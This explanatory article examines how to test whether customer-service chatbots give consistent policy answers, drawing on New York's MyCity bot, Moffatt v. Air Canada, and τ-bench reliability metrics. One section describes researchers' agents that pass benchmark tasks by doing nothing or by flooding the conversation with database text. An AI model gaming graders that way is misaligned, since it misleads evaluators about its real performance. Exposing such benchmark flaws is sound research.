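# Testing whether a customer-service chatbot gives the same policy answer every time

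## How support chatbots answer policy questions, and what inconsistency does to customers

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in writing, usually in a chat window on the company's website or in its app. Older chatbots matched each message to one of a fixed set of replies. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that has learned to write from a large amount of text, and they write a new reply to each message. Customers ask these bots where a parcel is or how to reset a password. They also ask about rules, such as whether a refund is due, how large a cancellation fee is, or who is eligible for a discount. A policy answer is what the bot tells a customer about a rule.

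A policy should apply equally to everyone it covers, so two customers who bought the same kettle on the same day and want to return it in the same condition should get the same answer. A chatbot that writes each reply from scratch can tell one of them that a refund is due and the other that it is not, and neither customer will know about the other. To find out how often this happens, a tester has to ask the bot the same question many times (in different words, as different customers, on different days) and compare the answers.

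Few published studies test whether a chatbot gives the same answer every time to questions about refunds, fees or eligibility. Most of the available evidence is indirect and comes from tests in which a bot completes whole support tasks, research on general question answering, and reports on bots that governments run for the public.

### From the customer's question to the policy answer

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent, such as a support chatbot, into a model, instructions and tools. A support chatbot usually also has a collection of company documents. Each of these parts can affect what the chatbot tells a customer about a refund.

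The model receives its instructions before the customer's first message. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide to building a support bot on the company's Claude models, gives example instructions for a fictional car insurer. They give the bot a name and a role, describe the insurer's products and opening hours, show a few model conversations, and set limits, including a ban on promises that the bot has no authority to make. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for support agents, the instructions for a telephone company's bot require it to deny requests that go against the policy, and to transfer a customer to a human only when the request is outside what the bot can do. The model has to interpret all of these instructions, which are written in ordinary prose. OpenAI also suggests having a model rewrite help-centre articles as numbered instructions, which means the company's rule is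 reworded one more time before it reaches the customer.

The instructions can also differ between customers. OpenAI's guide recommends templates with blanks that the software fills in, and its example inserts the customer's first name, how long they have been a member and what they tend to complain about. The model would then start with different instructions for two people who ask the same refund question.

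A short rulebook fits inside the chatbot's instructions, but a long one makes every reply slower and more expensive, so the chatbot looks up the relevant documents before it answers. This step is called retrieval. In the common method that Anthropic describes, software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the documents that best match the customer's question. The customer's phrasing therefore affects which rules the model receives.

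These collections vary in size. The one in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) has ten documents of product rules, a set of frequently asked questions and an editorial reference document, totaling about 47,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It comes with a map that specifies what each document covers and which source takes precedence. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 698 documents for an invented bank, covering topics such as annual fees, withdrawal limits and the conditions for closing an account. The average task in their benchmark requires 18.6 of these documents. The best system they tested completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, so that no search was required, the best score rose only to 39.7%. The models of early 2026 therefore often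 failed even when they had the right documents. These scores measure task completion, based on the final state of the bank's database, and not how often a policy answer was right.

Applying a rule also requires facts about the customer's case. Account tools let the bot look up when a parcel arrived or what kind of membership a customer has, and sometimes let it issue a refund. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play the customers, has seven look-up tools, and the bot must use the ones listed for each case before it decides. In 12 of its 132 policy items, the customer misremembers something and the record contradicts them. If a bot checks the record in one conversation and takes the customer's word in another, it will apply the same rule to different facts.

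Finally, the language model writes the reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model has read the right rule and the right record, and "Yes" has a 90% chance of opening the reply while "Unfortunately" has 10%. Then about one customer in ten gets a reply that begins like a refusal. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but the software draws the tokens of that reasoning in the same way.

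This design does not connect one customer's conversation with another's. In Anthropic's sample code, the program keeps a list of the messages in the current chat and sends the whole list to the model at every turn. Each new chat starts a new list, so the bot cannot look up what it answered in earlier chats. Below, "session" means one conversation that starts with no memory of earlier ones.

Anthropic's guide mentions consistency as a reason to use a bot, but only consistency of tone, since human agents "might vary in their communication styles". Its suggested targets include 100% accuracy for general company information and at least 95% accuracy in deciding when to bring in a human. None of its targets measures whether different customers get the same answer to the same question.

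### Consistent answers and correct answers

Take an invented shop that gives a full refund on any unopened item within 30 days of delivery. A customer ordered a kettle 33 days ago, received it 26 days ago and has not opened the box. Is a refund due? It is, although a bot that counts from the order date will get this wrong. A question like this, with all the facts that decide it fixed, is a test item. Suppose a tester asks it in ten separate sessions. The results could fall into any of four patterns:

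| | No session gives a wrong answer | At least one session gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sessions agree | Consistently right: the bot tells all ten customers that a full refund is due | Consistently wrong: the bot tells all ten that no refund is due |
| The sessions disagree | Mixed with hand-offs: the bot tells seven customers that a refund is due and passes three to a human | Mixed: the bot tells six customers that a refund is due and four that it is not |

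Consistency is different from correctness, since a chatbot can give the same answer every time and still misstate the company's policy. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*, noting that a model may be "internally consistent but factually incorrect". Perfect consistency is very easy to achieve, for example by refusing every refund.

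An accuracy score doesn't show whether a bot is consistent either. Two bots can each get 90% of answers right on a set of ten test questions, even if one is always right on nine questions and always wrong on the tenth, while the other is right nine times out of ten on every question. The first bot has one broken rule, which somebody can find and fix, and customers who ask about that rule at least all get the same treatment. With the second bot, any customer may get a wrong answer to any question. If its errors are independent and each question has a yes-or-no answer, two customers with identical facts will get opposite answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

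The hand-off cell is harder to judge. No customer in it hears anything false about the rule, but three have to wait for a human to tell them what the other seven learned at once. Whether that counts as a fault depends on the company's instructions. It would be a fault under the telephone company's policy in *τ²-Bench*, because the bot could have handled the request itself. In *PersonaChatBench*, passing the case to a manager is the correct outcome for 34 of the 132 items, and for another 68 the policy lets the bot offer this after a refusal. A tester therefore needs to know how the policy treats hand-offs for an item before scoring one.

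Novikova and colleagues also list some benefits of inconsistency: it can make a model's output more varied and creative, it may reflect adaptation to a user's needs, and it can prompt people to check what they read. The first two do little for a customer asking whether a refund is due. The third doesn't help a customer who asks only once, because that customer never sees the conflicting answers.

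### Different words and different facts

*Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) counts responses as consistent if they are similar enough in meaning, even when their wording and structure differ. For the kettle, "Yes, you can have your money back" and "Your parcel came 26 days ago, which is inside our 30-day window, so we will refund the full price" are the same policy answer, although only the second explains the reason.

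A difference in policy is easier to miss when the replies are worded alike. "Yes, you can return it, and we will deduct $6 for postage" starts like the first reply and could share most of its words, but the customer ends up with less money. "Yes, as long as you still have the receipt" adds a condition that the shop's rule does not contain. A useful comparison therefore has to cover the amount, the deadline and the conditions as well as the yes or no.

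Some answers should differ because the customers' circumstances differ. If the kettle had arrived 31 days ago, a refusal would be correct. Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in the customer's message. Shi and colleagues describe a customer who has lost a wallet and asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the bot to cancel it instead. A customer with a different card and history might send the same message and correctly get a freeze. A tester who compared only the messages and replies would mistake this for an inconsistency.

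A company's policy can make the right answer depend on how the customer behaves. In five of the items in *PersonaChatBench*, the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. A bot that follows such a policy is being consistent, even if one dislikes rewarding people for arguing. If the policy has no such clause, a bot is inconsistent when it gives a refund on the third complaint but refuses one to a more polite customer who accepts the refusal.

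The date matters as well. If the shop shortens its refund window on 1 June, answers from May and July should differ. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* limits its definition of consistency to a period in which the model doesn't change. For a support bot, the policy must also stay the same, or the tester needs to know exactly when it changed.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-documented case of a chatbot giving people conflicting answers about rules comes from New York City's government, which launched a bot for business owners in the autumn of 2023 as part of MyCity, its portal for public services. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages about running a business. It was an information service, so users asked it about the law rather than a company's refunds.

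In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup tested the bot. One question was whether New York landlords have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of rental assistance. They do, apart from a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, which HackerNoon republished in 2026, reports that the bot once gave a reporter the right answer. When ten other staff members asked the same question, it told all of them that landlords did not have to accept vouchers. Quartz then asked the bot a similar question about tenants on rental assistance and got "Yes" where The Markup had got "No".

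A bot that said yes at random one time in eleven would give exactly one yes and ten noes in about 39% of eleven-question trials, so random sampling of words is enough to explain the split. A change to the bot between the first question and the other ten would explain it equally well. The story gives no dates for the questions, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The most common answer can also be wrong. In this case, a tester who treated the majority reply as correct would have marked the only correct answer as an error.

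The Markup's April 2024 follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, gives a second example. A tenant attorney had asked the bot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord does not make repairs, and had posted its answer, a firm no. Reporters asked the bot the same question twice more, word for word, and both replies differed drastically from the one the attorney had received. One included a remark about being an AI language model and not a lawyer, which the reporters had never seen from this bot before. They suspected that the city was changing the bot as they typed. The city had also added a warning to the page against using the replies as professional advice, but the bot answered yes when asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

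The models behind support bots have improved a great deal since those reports, but this bot still had the problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, describes newer tests. When auditors asked about the disposal of business trash, the bot replied that it had no information. They asked again and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, while "5 year old kid" produced a full reply. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" affected the response. The auditors worried that people with learning disabilities, or with English as a second language, could be at a disadvantage.

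City officials acknowledged the inconsistencies and told the auditors that output from generative AI "may not always be consistent". They also claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. The Comptroller objected to their method and calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, using the number of questions asked as the denominator. The agency's own report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, and user feedback could not make up for that omission. In July and August people asked the bot more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 respondents clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Fifty of those ratings were negative, which suggests unhappy users, but someone who has seen one answer cannot report that it conflicts with somebody else's.

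Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York City in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and identified it as a budget saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February. In October, his administration proposed a rule for companies' customer-service bots. The rule would require access to a human and tell businesses to avoid incorrect responses, according to Sundaram (2026) in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*.

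### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The MyCity reports show that answers varied, but The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on a false one. The best source on a customer who demonstrably did is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices that the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. In a reply that Moffatt saved as a screenshot, the chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's site where Air Canada ruled out requests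 made after travel.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot's reply, booked a flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for $845.38 (all sums are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way over the telephone, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023. On 8 February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline did not pay.

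Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat. Air Canada also argued that the right information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. On 14 February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The damages look ten dollars short. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36,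 and the decision uses $1,630.36.)

People often cite this case when they discuss unreliable chatbots, but it shows only a conflict between two of Air Canada's own sources, the bot and the web page. The evidence is one conversation and one screenshot. Nobody asked the bot the same question in a second session, so it may well have given every grieving customer the same wrong answer, which would put it in the "consistently wrong" cell of the table. It is also unclear whether a language model was involved, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

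The case does establish that words alone can cost a customer money. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. The harm began with a chat message and did not require any change to a booking or account. Many tests of support bots use end-state grading, which scores a conversation by whether the final account records match the expected ones. Answering a question about a rule should not change the records, so this conversation would have passed.

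The chatbot wrongly told Moffatt yes, and that kind of error tends to surface when the customer tries to collect. A wrong no is harder to notice. If a chatbot tells the owner of the unopened kettle on day 26 that the refund window has closed, the owner will probably keep the kettle. The shop then receives no refund request or complaint, so its records look the same as if the customer had never wanted a refund.

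## What tests of the final account records show and miss

Much of what researchers know about support bots comes from τ-bench, a test that the software company Sierra released in June 2024, and from its successors, such as *τ²-Bench*. The original has 165 tasks, 115 set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task the bot gets a written policy, a database of customers and their orders or bookings, and tools for reading and changing that database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that set out the customer's facts and manner. It might be told to ask for a flight on another day, for example, and to settle for a cancellation if the airline won't allow the change. After the conversation, a program gives the bot a score of 1 or 0.

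### How τ-bench scores a conversation

The score is the product of two checks, each of which can be 0 or 1:

reward = (final database matches) × (required strings appear)

For the database check, the task writer lists the changes a correct bot would make, such as cancelling one booking and issuing one refund of a set amount. The program makes those changes to a fresh copy of the database and compares the copy with the database as the bot left it. The bot scores 0 if there is any difference between them.

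The other check searches the bot's messages for any strings (short pieces of text, such as a price) that the task lists. The bot scores 1 if all of them appear and 0 if any is missing. If the task lists no strings, the bot automatically scores 1.

A program can check the final account records thousands of times and always get the same result from the same conversation. Nobody has to judge whether a reply was good, and the bot can take any steps that leave the records correct. But when the customer only wants information, a right answer and a wrong one can leave the same records, so this check can miss the error.

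Take the unopened kettle again, with a price of $40. It arrived 26 days ago and the shop allows 30 days from delivery, so a refund is due. Suppose the simulated customer has instructions to ask whether a refund is still possible, and then to say thanks and leave, whatever the answer. A correct bot would change nothing, so the expected database is the one from before the conversation. The task lists no strings. Two sessions go like this:

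| | What the bot tells the customer | Database | Strings | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session A | "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery, so we can refund the $40." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Session B | "No, you had 30 days from the order date, so we can't refund the $40." | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both conversations pass, even though one customer will send the kettle back and the other will keep it. Requiring certain strings in the reply doesn't help much, because both replies contain "refund", "30 days" and "$40". Requiring "Yes" would separate them, but it would also fail a bot that wrote "You can still get your money back".

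If the customer instead asks the bot to issue the refund, the expected database contains a $40 refund. Session B's final database lacks that refund, so session B scores 0. The test catches a wrong refusal whenever the customer asked for an action, as many τ-bench customers do.

A false promise is harder to catch. If the kettle had arrived 31 days ago, no refund would be due. A bot that told the customer to send it back and apply for the money later would leave the same records as a bot that correctly refused the refund. Air Canada's chatbot made this kind of promise to Jake Moffatt.

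*SABER* (2025), a paper on agents' mistakes in τ-bench and in programming tasks, separates the steps that change records from the steps that don't. Mistakes in steps that changed nothing had little or no effect on whether the agent succeeded. This finding is useful for raising a τ-bench score, but it is weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless to customers, because τ-bench defines success mostly by the records.

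### The agent that did nothing

Some requests in τ-bench go against the policy, and the bot should refuse them. The right outcome is then an unchanged database, which a bot can also produce by doing nothing. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a University of Illinois project that looks for faults in tests of AI agents, demonstrates this with an agent that takes no action. That agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 results, passed about 35%. The shop tasks were much less vulnerable because only 6% of them contain an impossible request.

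The lab also built an agent that floods the conversation with text from the database. It scored 40% because that text included the strings required for one more task.

UIUC Kang Lab later released a patch so that the do-nothing agent no longer reaches 38%. (The announcement has the date 14 June 2024, apparently a slip for 2025, since an entry from the month before mentions a paper's acceptance at a 2025 conference.)

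Even with a rule against silent agents, the final database doesn't show whether the bot explained the policy correctly. Those 19 tasks are the closest the airline set comes to asking about a rule, because the customer wants something the policy forbids and the bot should explain that. The database would look the same whether the bot refused and gave the right reason, refused and invented a deadline, or agreed to the request and never carried it out.

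### What repeated trials add

A single run of each task can't show whether the bot would pass the next time. τ-bench therefore has a second score, pass^k, which estimates the chance that a bot passes the same task in every one of k separate trials:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of times the bot attempted the task, c is the number of times it passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a bot passes three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts consist of two passes, so the task contributes 3/6 = 0.5 to pass^2. It contributes 0.75 to pass^1, which is ordinary accuracy. A similar-looking score, pass@k, requires only one pass in k trials. That makes sense for a programmer who can try again and keep the attempt that works, but a customer who has heard a wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

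Repeated trials can distinguish the two bots described earlier, which both get 90% of answers right. The bot with a single broken rule has a pass^8 of 90%. The bot that can slip on any question has an expected pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%, so if eight customers ask it the same question, there is about a 57% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer.

Pass^k works only if a wrong answer counts as a failure. Both kettle sessions passed, so their pass^2 is 1. The agent that did nothing scored 38% for every value of k, even though a steady score normally indicates a dependable bot.

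In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o passed fewer than half of all the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25%, but those scores are now out of date. In March 2026 the maintainers released τ³-bench, which has corrected tasks and adds spoken conversations and banking tasks, and they have marked the original code as outdated. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many suppliers, still runs the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. On 20 November 2026 its top score was 80.0%, from GPT-5.1. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host each model, so its list is not a good guide to what the newest models can do.

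The bank tasks are much harder than the airline tasks, as the low scores in *τ-Knowledge* suggest. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reused both sets of tasks and their scoring to test how well models can build a support bot. Each model built three bots, and each bot attempted every task three times. The score takes one attempt from each bot, keeps the lowest result, and averages over all such combinations. Claude Opus 5 scored 68% on the airline tasks and 24.3% on the bank tasks, using different building software for each. One bad build in three lowers these scores a lot, so they can't be compared with ordinary pass rates.

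All of these scores come from the same kind of check on the final records, so a bot could do well on any of them and still give the kettle's owner either answer.

### Fifteen models on 26 checked tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) both repeated requests and reworded them without changing the facts or the correct outcome. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks such as finding a fact on the web.

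The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because *SABER* had identified errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the cleaned set, some of the expected databases contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by including cancellations it forbids or compensation the customer hadn't qualified for. Other tasks had the wrong passenger details or referred to past dates. A bot that followed the rules would have failed some of these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 52.8% of the original 50 tasks and 71.8% of the checked 26, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

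Each model attempted each task five times. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The team set it to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable token. Some variation remains even then, for example because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change with the load on the server. Models that write out their reasoning first don't offer this setting, so they ran on their suppliers' defaults. A shop's chatbot that picks its words at random may well vary more than the models tested at temperature zero.

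GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real customers, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. In τ-bench, the reworded text goes to the simulated customer, which is also instructed to keep using that style in its later messages. The new wording therefore reaches the bot only through the simulated customer's messages. The New York auditors' test was more direct because they sent their rewordings to the bot themselves.

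Two of the paper's twelve measures are relevant to policy answers. The first is outcome consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that pass, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, while one that passes half the time scores 0. A task's score also equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs end differently. For the bot that is right nine times in ten, that chance is 18%, so the score is 0.64.

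The other measure, prompt robustness, is a ratio:

prompt robustness = accuracy with rewordings / accuracy with the original wording

Anything above 1 counts as 1.

An early version of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results site. The old formula overestimated the spread of results that can take only two values, pass or fail. It gave −0.25 for any task with both passes and failures in five runs, and the software changed negative scores to 0. A task with four passes in five was therefore rated completely inconsistent, the same as one with three. Four readers independently reported the error, and the corrected formula gives these two tasks 0.36 and 0.04. Anyone quoting these scores should check which version they come from.

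Even after the correction, Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all the models. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. The least accurate model, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15.

Corrected airline scores for seven models are on the Google page and on Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

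| Model | Release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.83 |
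| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1.00 |

The tracker doesn't list the number of mixed tasks, but it can be calculated. The accuracies fit three runs per task rather than the paper's five (GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 passes out of 78). With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree and 1/9 if one differs, so the average score gives the number of mixed tasks, which is five for GPT-5.5. Two of the three pairs of runs disagree in each mixed task, so about 13% of all GPT-5.5's pairs disagree.

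With only three runs, a bot that passes a task 90% of the time will produce three identical results 73% of the time, and its expected score is 0.76 rather than the 0.64 it would approach over many runs. The formula describes the runs that took place, as the team intended, but the scores are too high as estimates of what a long series of customers would experience.

The newest models in the table are more consistent than Google's models from 2025, but consistency does not rise steadily with accuracy. Google's smaller Flash model scores higher than the larger Pro model on outcome consistency in both pairs. Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern more widely and suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs differ more. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model here, failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks on every run. It still scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on outcome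 consistency, and its prompt robustness is perfect, partly because it had so few passes that could turn into failures.

Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed, while several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the airline bot having only a few valid sequences of actions to choose from, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same booking. If they are right, the τ-bench figures are probably too optimistic for policy answers, because a bot that explains a refund rule in its own words can go wrong in far more ways than one that only decides whether to cancel a flight.

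### What the two formulas leave out

Outcome consistency is calculated from passes and failures, so it doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a hotel charges $40 for a late cancellation, but its bot tells five customers the fee is $25 and another five that it is $60. Every answer is wrong, so the pass rate p is 0 and the score is (0 − 1)² = 1, the best possible, even though one fee is more than twice the other. To detect this inconsistency, a tester has to record the amount each customer was told.

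Rabanser and colleagues write that low outcome consistency would have exposed the conflicting answers of New York's MyCity chatbot, which is only partly true. Only one of the eleven answers The Markup got about housing vouchers was right, so p is 1/11 and the score is 0.67. That is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's average in the table, so it might not have alarmed anyone. Someone would also have had to mark the answers as right or wrong. If a test had graded only records, all eleven answers would have passed and the score would have been 1.

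Prompt robustness has a different weakness. It compares two averages, so it misses changes on individual tasks that cancel out. Suppose a bot attempts ten tasks, passing tasks 1 to 6 with the original wording and tasks 3 to 8 with a rewording. Accuracy is 60% both times, and prompt robustness is 0.6/0.6 = 1. Yet four of the ten outcomes depended on the wording, since tasks 1 and 2 went from pass to fail and tasks 7 and 8 went from fail to pass.

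Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in a real score. GPT-5.5 has a prompt robustness of 1.00 and 79.5% accuracy, so 20.5% of its runs failed. In the worst case, rewording the prompts could turn all of those failures into passes and an equal number of passes into failures. That would change 41% of the outcomes but leave the ratio at 1.00. Nothing suggests that the real figure was anywhere near that high, but the ratio can't rule it out.

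A low ratio is more informative because it shows that some tasks that passed with the original wording failed with the new one. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.87, for example, means that its accuracy fell from 60.3% to about 52.6%. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a bot that did much better with sloppy typing than with careful sentences would still get a perfect score.

### Checks on what the bot says

These benchmarks also check some of what the bot says. τ-bench requires certain strings in the bot's replies, and its successors still check for facts that the bot must tell the customer. The check works best with amounts. If a customer asks what the late cancellation fee is and the task requires "$40", a bot that says $25 fails, even though no record has changed. A company could write a set of tasks like this for its fees and deadlines.

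Checking for a required string shows only that the text appears somewhere in the conversation. If the string is "$40", the reply "The fee is $40, but we always waive it for members" passes even if the hotel has no such waiver. If the string is "40", without the dollar sign, a reply that gives the fee as "$140" also passes.

A judge model is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or whether two answers agree. It can do better because it reads whole sentences. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the full airline conversations and check them for rule violations. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The rules they analysed cover changes the customer didn't authorise, wrong amounts in transactions, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who try to talk their way around the policy. These rules all concern what the bot does or allows, so none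 covers Session B's error of telling a customer with a valid claim that the 30 days were over. The researchers do have a rule against stating false information as fact, but they list it for GAIA, not for the airline conversations.

EVA-Bench, a test of bots that speak with customers, scores faithfulness as well as task completion, and it has a rule against leaving a customer with a false view of the company's policy. Air Canada's chatbot would have broken that rule, and so would the bot in session B. A tester who applied the rule to many sessions of the same item would catch a bot that is right with some customers and wrong with others.

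The rule still applies to one conversation at a time. Two different false answers both fail, so the hotel's bot, with its $25 and $60 fees, would seem to make the same mistake each time. Two answers can also conflict when neither is clearly false. The shop refunds unopened items, but a customer might have cut the tape on the kettle's box without lifting the lid. The bot might treat the box as opened in one session and refuse the refund, then treat it as unopened in another and agree. Each reply fits the text of the policy, and a judge who reads only one conversation could reasonably accept either. One customer would get $40 and the other nothing, and a tester would find the conflict only by comparing the two replies.

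## Choosing the policy questions and rewording them

Before testing the bot, a tester has to settle the right answer to each question and the facts that determine it. Otherwise an error in the test can look like an error by the bot, as it did in τ-bench's faulty airline tasks.

### From a clause to a test item

Suppose the shop that sold the kettle has three clauses on returns:

- Unopened items: full refund within 30 days of delivery.
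- Opened headphones and headsets: full refund within 14 days of delivery.
- Faulty items: repair or refund within one year of delivery.

A customer wants to return an opened headset after 20 days. The tester starts from the second clause and lists every fact that could change the answer: the type of product, whether the customer has opened it, the number of days since delivery, and whether it has a fault. The fault isn't in the second clause, but it matters because the third clause would override the second if the headset were faulty, so the tester has to read the whole policy for each item. The tester then sets a fixed value for each fact (a headset, opened, 20 days, no fault). With these values, no refund is due.

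It helps to split the clause into parts first. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that have to follow an organisation's own rules, divides each clause into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the reply it governs) and an effect (what it allows, requires or forbids). Gaps show up quickly this way. If the shop had written only "14 days", the trigger would be incomplete, because nobody could tell whether to count from the order or the delivery.

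The tester also decides where the bot will find each fact. In *PersonaChatBench*, the customer's opening message states a goal and an identity but leaves out the deciding facts, so the bot has to ask for them or look them up. Real customers often write like that, but a wrong answer may then come from a failed look-up rather than from a mistake about the rule. Putting every fact in the message is simpler for a first test.

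If the facts are in a test account, the tester has to move the dates forward between runs. A headset that arrived on 3 May has been with the customer for 20 days on 23 May and for 34 days two weeks later. If the customer had left it unopened, the correct answer would have changed from yes to no in between, and a tester who forgot this would wrongly blame the bot for changing its answer.

The answer key for the headset contains the decision (no refund), the deadline (14 days from delivery, so it passed six days ago), and the text and version of the clause. It should also list what the reply must not contain, such as a 30-day limit or a promise to make an exception, and whether the bot may hand the customer to a human. Liu and colleagues wrote a list for every question of what the reply must provide and avoid. Their judge model's labels matched human labels on 80.5% of 200 replies when it used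 the list, and on 56.5% when it used the full set of policies. Even with the list, it missed 30.4% of the errors.

A second person then writes an answer from the facts and the policy, without seeing the answer key. If that answer differs from the key, either someone made a mistake or the policy allows both readings.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) automates part of this check. A judge model gives each task two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and one for how well it follows from the policy. Among low-scoring airline tasks written by language models, the researchers found expected behaviours with invented steps, missing questions or confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. The scores agreed only moderately with those of a human annotator on 50 tasks, with rank correlations between 0.32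 and 0.67 (1 would mean an identical ranking). A company could use such scores to decide which answer keys to reread first, but I would still want a person to read them all.

### Which clauses to test

A simple way to rank clauses is to multiply the number of customers who ask about each one by the amount at stake in a typical case. If 3,000 customers a month ask the shop about a $5 delivery charge, 900 ask about returning opened items worth $60, and 40 ask about a $900 refund for a failed installation, the results are $15,000, $54,000 and $36,000, so opened items come first. The delivery charge would come first if the shop ranked only by number of customers, and the installation refund would if it ranked only by amount. The results don't predict losses, since nobody yet knows how often the bot is wrong. They also give too little weight to rules where the main harm from a wrong answer isn't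 financial, such as who qualifies to keep a phone line connected.

The traffic figures have to come from chat logs, which also show which clauses customers raise together. This turns out to matter a lot. Liu and colleagues report an audit of 1,000 real exchanges from the chatbots of a business they call Company M. Human annotators recorded how many policies applied to each reply and whether the reply was wrong:

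| Policies that applied | Replies | Wrong replies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |

A test with only one-policy questions would represent about a third of these replies and only 18% of the errors. Nearly half the replies involved several policies, so a test meant to match real customer traffic should have a similar share of multi-policy questions. The audit covers one company and counts wrong replies. Nobody asked the same question twice, so the bots may have given some of those wrong answers every time.

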